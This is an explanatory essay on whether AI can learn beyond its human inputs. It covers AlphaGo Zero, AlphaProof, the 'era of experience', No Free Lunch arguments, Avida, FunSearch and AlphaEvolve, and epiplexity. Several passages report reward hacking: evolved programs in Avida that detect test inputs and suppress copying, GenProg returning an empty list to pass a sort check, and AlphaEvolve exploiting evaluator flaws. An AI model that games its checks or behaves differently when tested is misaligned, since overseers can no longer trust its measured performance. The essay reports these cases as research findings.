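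Network design also mattered a great deal. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of network from image recognition, which added over 600 Elo points compared with AlphaGo Lee's design. Using one network instead of two to suggest moves and forecast the winner added about 600 more. Together these gains are more than three times AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over AlphaGo Master. The researchers also tuned the search automatically, using a network from a preliminary run.

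A small set of rules can produce an enormous amount of training data because a computer can apply them quickly. If a typical game lasted 200 moves, at 0.4 seconds of thinking per move, the 4.9 million games would take about 12 years to play one after another. AlphaGo Zero could play many at once and finish in three days. It could also try 1,600 continuations from the same position, while a person can't go back and retry a real decision.

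The simulator also has to be accurate. If a learned simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and never recovers from an error, it has only a 61% chance of still being right after 50 steps. A search for the best outcome may also favour the simulator's errors, because it will rate an impossible move highly if the simulator predicts that the move wins.

The result also has to be unambiguous, and even Go needed some adjustment. Under the rules people normally use, the score isn't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled who controls which parts of the board. Early in training, the program often wouldn't have settled this, so the researchers trained it with Tromp-Taylor scoring, which gives every final position a definite score. They used Chinese rules for the matches.

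Self-play also helps in such games because both players improve together, so the opponent is always at about the right level, and one side earns a reward in every game. Developers who train language models against verifiers, by contrast, have to keep finding problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

### StarCraft, proofs and robot hands

DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) played StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies in real time and see only part of the map. At each step there are about 10²⁶ possible actions. Random play would almost never find a sensible strategy, so DeepMind first trained the network to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. Imitation alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Self-play against a varied group of opponents then raised it above 99.8%. This phase also penalised drift from human play, much as RLHF penalises drift from the starting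 model. A version trained without human data was far weaker than the one that only imitated.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, which checks them exactly, so an attempted proof has as clear a result as a game of Go. But Lean doesn't supply theorems worth proving or a way to start proving them. DeepMind took a network pretrained on code and mathematical text and fine-tuned it on proofs written by people. It then used a language model to translate about a million problems written by people into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove.

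According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, it solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they scored at the level of a silver medallist.

A robot that learns without human demonstrations can still depend heavily on human engineering, because people usually have to build both the simulator and the reward. In 2019, OpenAI trained a neural network to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice and no demonstrations. The network earned points for moving the cube closer to the desired arrangement and 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping it. The simulator varied properties such as friction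 and the cube's size to prepare the network for the real world. A conventional algorithm decided which face to turn, so the network only had to learn the finger movements. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts after scrambles of 15 turns, but in only 20% after the hardest scrambles.

### The case for an era of experience

Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argue in a 2025 essay that human data limits progress in two ways. First, developers have used most of the high-quality sources in mathematics, programming and science, or soon will. Second, imitation is unlikely to produce new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries, because these lie beyond what people already know. A model trained on the thought of 300 years ago, for example, might explain everything in Newton's terms. Silver also said, in a talk reported by Physics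 World (2025), that giving a machine human knowledge leaves open how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

Silver and Sutton's essay builds on Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" from 2019. As The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises it, the largest advances have come from machines with a lot of computation and little built-in knowledge, not from human insight. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three periods: an era of simulation, which includes AlphaGo; an era of human data, which includes GPT-3; and an era of experience, which began in 2024 with AlphaProof. AlphaProof had first learned from human proofs. Silver and Sutton allow for such a start, but they expect data from a system's own experience to become far larger than the human data it started with.

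"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that future agents act and observe over months or years and learn from grounded rewards, which depend on what happens in the world. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward would come from somebody baking the cake and eating it. A rater who only reads the recipe has to guess how the cake will turn out, and may reject an unfamiliar method that works better than the usual one.

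Someone still has to decide how to calculate a grounded reward. Silver and Sutton describe an agent that helps a user get fitter and is rewarded based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If a low resting heart rate counted for too much, the agent could do well by recommending a drug that slows the heart. Silver and Sutton propose that a second network combine the measurements and adjust the reward whenever the user is dissatisfied. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that misleading feedback could move such a reward further from the user's goal. Flattering chatbots are a reason to take this objection seriously, since users' immediate approval can favour an answer that harms them later.

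Starting without human examples can also be impractically slow. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with ten options at each, and only one sequence earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem, but AlphaStar needed human games to get started. *Thoughts on Sutton* argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary and lie on a continuum. The results from AlphaStar and AlphaProof support this view, since imitation made early success likely enough for both systems to then improve through reinforcement learning.

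Nobody can make the physical world run faster. A wheat breeder gets one harvest a year. Planting a million plots at once produces more data, but the breeder still has to wait another year to test a change based on the results. A learned model like MuZero's might let an agent plan with fewer real trials, but the agent would first need enough experience to make the model accurate. *The Shape of the Ask* raises the further difficulty of dealing with other people. An agent learning to teach or negotiate has to find out what particular people want and how they react, and it can't reset them to try again.

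### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). Its plan goes further than the 2025 essay. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, describes a "superlearner" that would acquire all its knowledge from its own experience, starting with basic motor skills, without pretraining or imitation.

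In June 2026 Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable had no product at that point. In September Ineffable announced six senior hires, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. These announcements are about money, computers and staff, so the game-playing programs are still the best evidence for Ineffable's approach.

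Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, a former student. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) gives the lab's goal as a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the agent would learn from each moment as it comes, without storing or replaying data. This would rule out AlphaGo Zero's method of training on positions from its most recent 500,000 games.

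Oak Lab's first research post is about a narrower problem, how much each parameter should change after a mistake. Suppose a program predicts rain from the humidity and the last digit of a passing car's number plate. After each mistake, standard training changes the parameters for both inputs, so the program keeps reacting to coincidences in the number plates. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, gives each parameter its own step size, which sets how far one mistake can move that parameter. The step size grows when successive corrections point the same way and shrinks when they keep reversing. The program would therefore keep learning from the humidity but almost stop learning from the number plates.

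Sutton and Javed extended this to neural networks and report that their version, NetworkIDBD, learned the real pattern in tests where standard training fit the noise. The design Sutton sets out in *The Oak Architecture* has three main features: separate step sizes, components that all keep learning, and an agent that keeps creating its own abstractions. The tests support only the first of these, and they are far from demonstrating the trillion-parameter agent that the lab hopes to build within five to ten years.

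Sutton also opposes using synthetic data to make up for a shortage of human text. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his co-founder Javed called it "a big mistake". One reason is what Sutton calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is always far more complex than any agent or simulator. He also says that nobody can generate synthetic data for other people's minds. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...* adds that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that "The Bitter Lesson" warned against.

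Developers already use synthetic data on a large scale. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and Nvidia has released a synthetic corpus of about 10 trillion tokens. Sutton's objections are weakest for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and nobody has to model the physical world or another person. They are stronger for a simulated patient or customer, whose reactions can reflect only what the simulator's makers knew or what its model had learned.

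The same argument applies to simulated worlds, on which Silver and Sutton, who wrote the 2025 essay together, now seem to differ. *The Shape of the Ask* reports that Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that simulated experience was one of the ways machines should learn. Huang and Lin describe Ineffable's agent as learning in "a world built to teach it". By Sutton's reasoning, such a world would leave out most of the real one. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem, because a program that applies the rules of Go correctly reproduces the whole game.

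## Where do the results of evolutionary algorithms come from?

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it needed a neural network, a tree search and the exact rules of Go. Evolutionary algorithms can start with just a candidate to copy and alter, and a fitness function, which scores the copies. The biologist Richard Dawkins described a famous example in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), a program that turns random characters into a line from *Hamlet*: METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. One version has four steps:

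1. Write 28 random characters, each a capital letter or a space.
2. Make 100 copies, replacing each character with a random one 5% of the time.
3. Give each copy one point for every character that matches the phrase.
4. Make the best copy the new parent and return to step 2, stopping when a copy scores 28.

Inheritance and variation both happen in step 2, because a copy keeps most of its parent's characters and changes a few. Selection happens in step 4.

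With 27 possible characters in each of 28 places, there are 27²⁸ strings, or about 10⁴⁰, so specifying one takes 133 bits. A program that typed strings at random would need around 10⁴⁰ tries to find the target, but Dawkins's runs took between 41 and 64 generations. With 100 copies per generation, the four-step version takes only about 20 generations to correct even the last wrong letter, since about one copy in 2,000 corrects it without spoiling another.

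The program is fast because step 3 gives credit for partial success. If the full phrase scored 1 and everything else scored 0, the copies would drift at random. But the programmer had to type the whole phrase into the fitness function to give partial credit. The fitness function therefore contained all 133 bits of the answer before the program ran, and Dawkins pointed out that natural selection has no such distant target. The question is whether other evolutionary algorithms also output only what a programmer put in.

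### Averaging over every possible problem

A mathematical result from the 1990s seems to support the view that they do. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. A problem, f, assigns a score to every candidate. An algorithm chooses which candidate to test next using only the candidates it has already tested and their scores, and it never tests the same one twice. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any number of tests m, they proved that

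Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

Here d is any sequence of m scores, and the sum counts every possible problem once. So if all problems are equally probable, every algorithm does as well on average as blind search, which tests candidates at random. An algorithm that moves towards higher scores is then no better on average at finding them than one that moves towards lower scores.

The averaging matters a great deal, as a tiny example shows. Three boxes stand in a row and contain the scores 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Someone wants to find the 3 by opening two boxes:

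| Orders that can occur | Left box, then right | Middle box, then right |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| The four without the 1 in the middle | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

When every order can occur, both methods succeed equally often. Ruling out the two orders with a dip in the middle makes one method better. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, reviews a sharper version of the theorem that covers both cases. When all problems in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well if and only if every rearrangement of a problem's scores among the candidates gives a problem in the set.

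Häggström's *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* makes the original result less mysterious by explaining that choosing uniformly among all possible problems is the same as rolling a die separately for each candidate's score. The scores an algorithm has already seen then carry no information about the others, so it cannot use them to guide its search.

### Counting what the programmer put in

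William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design (the view that living things show signs of a designer), used the theorem to argue against Darwinian evolution. With the engineer Robert Marks, he later proposed a way to measure the help a search receives. In their notation, p is the probability that blind search finds the target and q is the probability that the actual search does. The active information is

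I = log₂(q/p)

*Conservation of Information in Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2009) gives the example of a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. Eight random tries open it with probability 8/100,000. Someone who knows that all the digits are even has only 3,125 combinations to consider, so the probability rises to 8/3,125. This is 32 times higher, which makes the active information 5 bits. If the hint is wrong and the digits are odd, the person never succeeds.

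They also analyse the *Hamlet* phrase, using a program that locks each correct letter in place and guesses the rest again, which the four-step program above doesn't do. After Q guesses it has the whole phrase with probability

q = (1 − (1 − 1/27)^Q)²⁸

For 100 guesses, q is about 52%. The probability that 100 random strings would include the phrase is about 8 × 10⁻³⁹, so the active information is about 126 bits. Dembski and Marks attribute this information to the programmer, who builds knowledge of the problem into the search, and they consider it wrong to say that evolutionary algorithms create new information.

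A programmer could perhaps find a good search by luck, so Dembski and Marks's *The Search for a Search* asks where the assistance comes from. Montañez's *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves a related limit. Averaged over all problems with the same number of targets, including those whose scores give no information about where the targets are, any algorithm has the same chance of success per test as blind search, p. An algorithm can therefore have a chance of at least q on no more than a fraction p/q of the problems, because a larger share would raise the average above p. So when blind search succeeds once in a million tests, an algorithm can have a 50% chance on at most one problem in 500,000. Picking out a problem that rare takes at least 19 bits, as many as the algorithm appeared to gain. Dembski still defends the general idea, and his *Nature's Missing Law of Information* announces a 2025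 monograph whose subtitle states that search processes "only redistribute existing information".

### Are real problems like random ones?

If evolution faced the average problem, changing one letter of an animal's DNA would affect its fitness as unpredictably as replacing the whole sequence. Häggström concludes that the theorem is irrelevant to biology, because similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness.

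*Fitness surfaces and searches* (Felsenstein and English, 2015) attributes the smoothness of fitness landscapes to ordinary physics. Distant things mostly interact weakly, so two changes that are each harmful are often harmful together. An organism can therefore improve by small steps without anyone having designed the landscape for it.

They also argue that selection helps even on a random landscape, but this argument is weaker. They imagine a sequence of 1,000 DNA letters that moves to the fittest of its 3,000 one-letter neighbours. After one move, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to be the best possible sequence. In English's simulations, sequences that kept moving until no neighbour was fitter were typically fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. But choosing the first move already requires testing 3,001 sequences. The best of 5,000 random sequences would also typically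 be fitter than about 99.98% of all sequences, so the advantage comes from how many sequences are tested and not from how they are chosen, as Wolpert and Macready's theorem predicts for a random landscape.

Another problem for Dembski and Marks is that, by their own calculation, making Q random tries instead of one adds about log₂ Q bits of active information. A blind search that runs for 1,024 tries therefore gains about 10 bits without any knowledge of the target. Active information measures how far a search beats a chosen baseline, but not what made it better. *Comments on Dembski-Marks's "active information"* (Panda's Thumb, 2007) similarly objects that Dembski and Marks take the logarithm of a probability ratio and rename it information.

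*Assessing, testing and estimating the amount of fine-tuning* (Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer, 2022) uses the quantity to test statistically whether an algorithm reaches its target more often than it would by chance. This use is reasonable, but in the paper's evolutionary models, the parameters representing outside knowledge typically include the strength of selection. A high score would then show that selection had occurred, whether or not anybody had planned it.

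Montañez presents his limit as an answer to critics who say that real problems aren't uniformly distributed. The limit does hold for any distribution, because it is on how many problems favour an algorithm, not on how often people or organisms meet them. Those problems can be a tiny share of all possible problems and still be common in practice, just as nearly all possible photographs look like static but cameras almost never take one that does.

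A fitness function can also be far simpler than its solutions. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts any set of numbers in order. "Sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible" fits on one line, but the best known network has 60 carefully arranged comparisons. Someone can write that line without knowing the network. Dembski could reply that the line already determines the answer, but only someone with unlimited time could find it by testing every network. The *Hamlet* program is unusual because its programmer knew the solution and typed it in.

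These replies don't answer the whole argument. An algorithm can beat blind search on average only if it suits the problems it meets, and something has to explain the match. Wolpert (2020) stresses in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that showing real problems aren't uniformly distributed isn't enough, because their actual distribution might favour a rival algorithm. Wolpert gives the example of choosing between learning methods by testing them on held-out data. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that did worst works as well as choosing the one that did best. The usual choice is sensible only if real problems are of a kind that rewards it, and nobody has specified exactly what kind that is.

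An algorithm can suit a problem without being designed with knowledge of that particular problem. McDermott argues that general-purpose algorithms already suit the problems people care about, partly because researchers kept the methods that worked and dropped the others. That selection is also human input, but a single method can work on many problems whose answers nobody knows.

The mathematician Meester accepts Häggström's case about biology but thinks computer simulations are different. Natural organisms evolve in a world that no biologist designed, whereas a programmer chooses both the fitness function and the algorithm with the goal in mind. He concludes that simulations reveal little about how complexity arises in the universe. One of his examples is an experiment with the program Avida.

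### Stepping stones in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied programs that copy themselves inside a simulated world. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Copying errors changed, added or removed instructions. Space was limited, so each new program replaced an existing one, and programs that copied themselves faster left more descendants.

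A program received extra processing time for calculating logic functions of two 32-bit strings. The simplest functions doubled its speed. The hardest, EQU, multiplied its speed by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever the two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was nand, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Calculating EQU takes at least five nands, plus other instructions to move the data. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

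They then varied the rewards:

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more programs than those in the first row, an average of 21.5 million different programs compared with 12.2 million. Both figures are tiny next to the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. The middle row covers 36 sets of rewards, each with ten populations, and EQU evolved at least once under every set. So EQU didn't depend on any particular simpler function or pair of them, but it never evolved when none of them was rewarded.

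Lenski and colleagues could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared after 111 steps, each with at least one mutation. The program then had 60 instructions, including 35 that could not be disabled, even singly, without destroying EQU. Simpler functions also used 22 of those 35. The mutation just before EQU had disabled one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed it, EQU disappeared. An algorithm that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

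Meester is right that the researchers made EQU reachable. They provided the nand instruction and gave larger rewards for harder functions, and the last row of the table shows how much the rewards mattered. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, similarly attribute the evolution of nand programs to problem-specific information, which they say the algorithms often extract inefficiently. But the researchers didn't have to know which functions would lead to EQU. They rewarded every function of one or two inputs except the one that repeats its input. The rule for the rewards takes a few lines and contains no program for EQU, and the 23 successful populations evolved many different programs for it.

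Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck", and answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. Their experiment shows that mutation and selection can build a complex function when simpler ones are useful, but it can't show how often simpler ones are useful in nature.

### When the score and the goal come apart

If evolution only returned what programmers had put in, its results should seldom surprise them. Lehman and others (2018) collected dozens of surprises from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Many of them came from fitness functions that didn't measure what their authors had intended:

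- Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed over the ground, hoping to see them walk or crawl. Some grew into tall, stiff towers that fell over, which gave them a high speed for a moment.
- A program called GenProg tried to repair faulty software. One test checked whether the numbers in a list came out in order. GenProg's solution was to return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order.
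- Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted the ones that outpaced their parents. The survivors were programs that responded to the inputs used in the test by not copying themselves at all. When he made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, programs evolved that used their faster methods only some of the time, so some of them passed.

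In each case people wrote the fitness function and the simulator, but they didn't know or want the solution that evolved. The falling towers came from a loophole in Sims's scoring rule, which the algorithm found by trying bodies he wouldn't have thought of. These cases also show how much evolutionary algorithms depend on the evaluator. In GenProg's case, a better test would also have compared the contents of the list before and after sorting, but a person would have had to think of adding that comparison.

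### Dropping the fixed goal

A score that measures progress towards a goal can also lead evolution into a dead end. Suppose robots in a maze earn points for finishing close to the exit. A robot that drives into an alley beside the exit scores well, even if a wall blocks the way, and its descendants have to score worse before they can get out.

In novelty search, the algorithm ignores the exit and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who introduced the method, defined the novelty of a robot x as

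novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, nᵢ)

where n₁ to n_k are the k robots, from the current population and an archive of earlier ones, that finished closest to x. In a 2011 experiment with a difficult maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3.

The researchers still decided what counted as different, and they chose to compare final positions. In a maze, robots that keep stopping in new places will eventually reach the exit. If the researchers had compared how often each robot's wheels turned, the algorithm might have filled its archive with new ways of spinning on the spot. The maze's walls also limited where robots could stop. When the researchers opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit.

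Coevolution replaces a fixed test with other evolving candidates. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved networks for sorting 16 numbers. His best network without coevolution used 65 comparisons. He then let the test cases evolve too, with those that exposed networks' mistakes surviving. The best network from this process used 61 comparisons, one more than the best human design. AlphaZero's self-play is similar, but it trains a neural network instead of breeding a population.

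McDermott notes that the usual no-free-lunch result doesn't apply to coevolution. An algorithm that tests its champion only against weak opponents wastes those tests and can do systematically worse than random search. The choice of opponents therefore matters even on average over every possible problem. Hillis no longer had to choose the test cases, but he still defined a mistake as any output whose numbers were out of order.

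POET, described by Rui Wang and others in 2019, evolves tasks and trains agents to perform them. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and the first course is nearly flat. The program repeatedly does the following:

1. It trains each walker on its own course.
2. It alters existing courses, for example by making a gap wider or a stump taller. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers, and gives priority to those least like earlier courses.
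3. It tries walkers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained by the same method on those courses from the start could not. Moving copies of walkers between courses helped in unexpected ways. One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground on one knee. A copy moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When it returned to the flat course, it soon did better than the original.

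POET generated the sequence of courses itself, but the researchers chose the walker's body, the physics, the kinds of obstacle, the points for moving forward, and the scores at which a course counted as too easy or too hard. POET could make stumps taller for as long as the simulator ran, but it could never produce a door, because no setting described one. A later version removed part of this limit by generating more varied ground, though its walkers still learned only to cross terrain.

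### Language models that propose the changes

Random changes rarely improve a program. Most mutations in Avida were harmful or made no difference, and in an ordinary programming language a random change to the text usually stops the program from running. A language model trained on human code can instead write changes that a programmer might try.

Google DeepMind used this in FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and others described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). One of their problems was to find large cap sets. In eight dimensions, the points are the 3⁸ = 6,561 lists of eight numbers that are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of points with no three in a line. The researchers wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. They left one function, which calculates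 the priority, for FunSearch to improve:

1. FunSearch picks a few of the best functions so far and puts them into a prompt.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The researchers' program builds a cap set with it and counts the points.
4. FunSearch stores the new function with its score and discards it if it doesn't run.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that one early success doesn't displace the alternatives. It found a cap set of 512 points, where the largest previously known had 496. Because FunSearch outputs a program rather than just a list of points, mathematicians could read the program and look for patterns. FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into bins that wasted less space than standard methods.

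AlphaEvolve (2025), also from DeepMind, can change whole files of code instead of one function, and it uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of its kind, which came from Volker Strassen's work in 1969. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

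DeepMind's researchers tested AlphaEvolve's parts by removing them one at a time. On two mathematical tasks, results got worse when the model always revised the original program instead of building on earlier improvements, when the prompts contained less background, and when only a small language model proposed the changes. So the model and the search both contributed to the results. The researchers did not test a version without an evaluator, because the algorithm would have no way to choose which programs to keep.

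Evidence from outside DeepMind is more mixed. Zhang and others (2024) compared methods like FunSearch with asking a model for many independent solutions, across several models and design problems. Evolutionary search generally helped, but how much it helped varied greatly with the model and the problem. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simpler methods matched or beat elaborate evolutionary ones on mathematical bounds, the design of AI agents and machine learning competitions. On the mathematical problems, the expert knowledge in the prompt and the way people had set up the space of solutions mattered more than the search procedure.

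That finding fits the design of FunSearch. Its researchers asked the model only for a priority function, which ensured that every program that ran would produce a valid cap set and could be compared with the others by size. A model asked to list 512 points directly would nearly always include three in a line. The restriction helped a great deal, although the researchers didn't know which function would work or that a set of 512 points existed.

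The evaluator also remains a weak point. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in 2025. They found that it readily exploited flaws in the evaluators, for instance where one tolerated small numerical errors that a real solution couldn't contain. They had to rewrite evaluators to fix these flaws, much as Ofria had to change his test in Avida. Expert advice in the prompt also tended to improve the results.

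TTT-Discover, a successor to AlphaEvolve from January 2026, uses reinforcement learning to keep training an open language model during the search, on the one problem being solved. AlphaEvolve's models stay fixed and learn about a problem only from earlier programs in the prompt. TTT-Discover's training favors a single excellent solution over a good average. The system improved on AlphaEvolve's bound for a problem of Paul Erdős's about overlapping sets of numbers, and wrote faster code for graphics processors. The new training data comes from the model's own attempts, but a program that people wrote for that problem still scores them.

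## Can computation alone produce something worth learning?

AlphaGo Zero, POET and TTT-Discover all learn from data that a computer produced by following instructions. Two results from information theory seem to show that such data can't contain anything new.

The first is the data processing inequality. Let W be something a person wants to know, X some data about it, and Y anything that a computer produces from X. Then

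I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

The mutual information I(X; W) is the average number of bits of information that X contains about W. Suppose W is tomorrow's weather and X is a barometer reading. A program can plot the reading or write essays about it, but its output can't contain more information about tomorrow's weather than the reading did.

The second result is about Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x. For any fixed transformation f,

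K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on x. For example, the first billion digits of π would fill about 415 megabytes, but a program of a few hundred characters can print them, so their Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits. Dembski's claim that search only redistributes existing information is similar in spirit.

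*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Kolmogorov measure of information gives a strange result for AlphaZero. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short. But the trained network has tens of millions of parameters, which store megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. By the Kolmogorov measure, the network contains hardly any information, because a short program containing the rules, the algorithm and a random seed would produce the same network.

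Both results are correct, but neither accounts for how long a computation takes. Someone with unlimited time wouldn't need AlphaZero's network, because a short program called minimax can find the best move in any chess position by trying every continuation to the end of the game. No existing computer could finish this search. Similarly, a number determines its prime factors, so learning them gives someone with unlimited time zero bits of new information, however hard they are to find.

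### Separating structure from noise

Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit, T. They consider programs that can, within T steps, generate samples of some data and calculate the probability P(x) of any particular sample x. One way to send the data to somebody is to send such a program first, which takes |P| bits, and then send the data in a code based on the program's probabilities. The best program, P*, minimises the expected total length:

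|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, written S_T. It measures how much structure an observer with that time limit can extract. The second term, calculated with P*, is the time-bounded entropy, H_T, which measures how much still looks random to that observer.

Suppose the data are a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. A program that treats the coin as fair might take 100 bits, and encoding the tosses with it would take a million more. A program that uses the 90% figure might take 110 bits, but encoding the tosses would then take only about 469,000. The dataset therefore contains very little to learn despite its size, with an epiplexity of about 110 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 469,000 bits.

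A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from a truly random one. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator stretches k bits into n, then for observers limited to polynomial time,

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant and ε is the tiny advantage that a fast test might have in telling the two kinds of string apart. For strings of a million bits, the measures compare as follows:

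| String | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 bit | Very low | Very low |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very low |
| Pseudorandom, from a 256-bit seed | At most 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Very low |

The pseudorandom string is close to the repetitive one in Shannon entropy, the usual measure of information. But the pseudorandom string is more like the coin tosses to anyone who can't search through 2²⁵⁶ seeds. None of the three strings has much structure to learn.

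### Three short rules, three different results

To find computed data with more structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The researchers trained transformers to look at a row of 64 cells and predict what it would be 48 steps later, and estimated both quantities for 100 million predicted tokens:

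| Rule | New value of each cell | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1 | Low | High |
| 54 | Its own old value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | High | Medium |

Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out and the pattern moves 48 cells to the right, which the models learned quickly. The models made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, their predictions kept improving slowly as they got more computation. All three rules are short and take about the same work to run, so neither the length of a program nor its running time shows how much a model can learn from its output.

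The researchers estimated epiplexity from the training process, because a network's file size would greatly overstate how much it had learned. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss on each new token exceeded the final loss. If the excess averaged 0.1 bits over 100 million tokens, the estimate would be 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. Random data would give an estimate of zero, because the loss never falls. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, though the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly. Both estimates depend on the kind of network, so a different kind might learn more or less from the same data.

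In another experiment, some models had to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54 directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With more computation, the direct models at first learned more structure, probably recurring patterns and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the estimated epiplexity suddenly dropped and the models that wrote out rows did better overall, probably because they had learned the short rule and were applying it. Much of what the direct models learned was therefore a substitute for computation they couldn't do. AlphaZero's network can similarly be seen as a large collection of shortcuts for a search that nobody can complete.

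### What is proved and what is only measured

The theorem about pseudorandom strings shows that a fixed program can greatly increase time-bounded entropy, from about 256 bits to about a million in the example, but the added entropy is all noise. For structure, Finzi and colleagues prove only that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length. That logarithm is only about 20 for a million bits, and the proof doesn't give an example of such data.

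These theorems also assume that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would settle the P versus NP question.

The evidence that short programs can produce a lot of structure is experimental. Finzi and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length.

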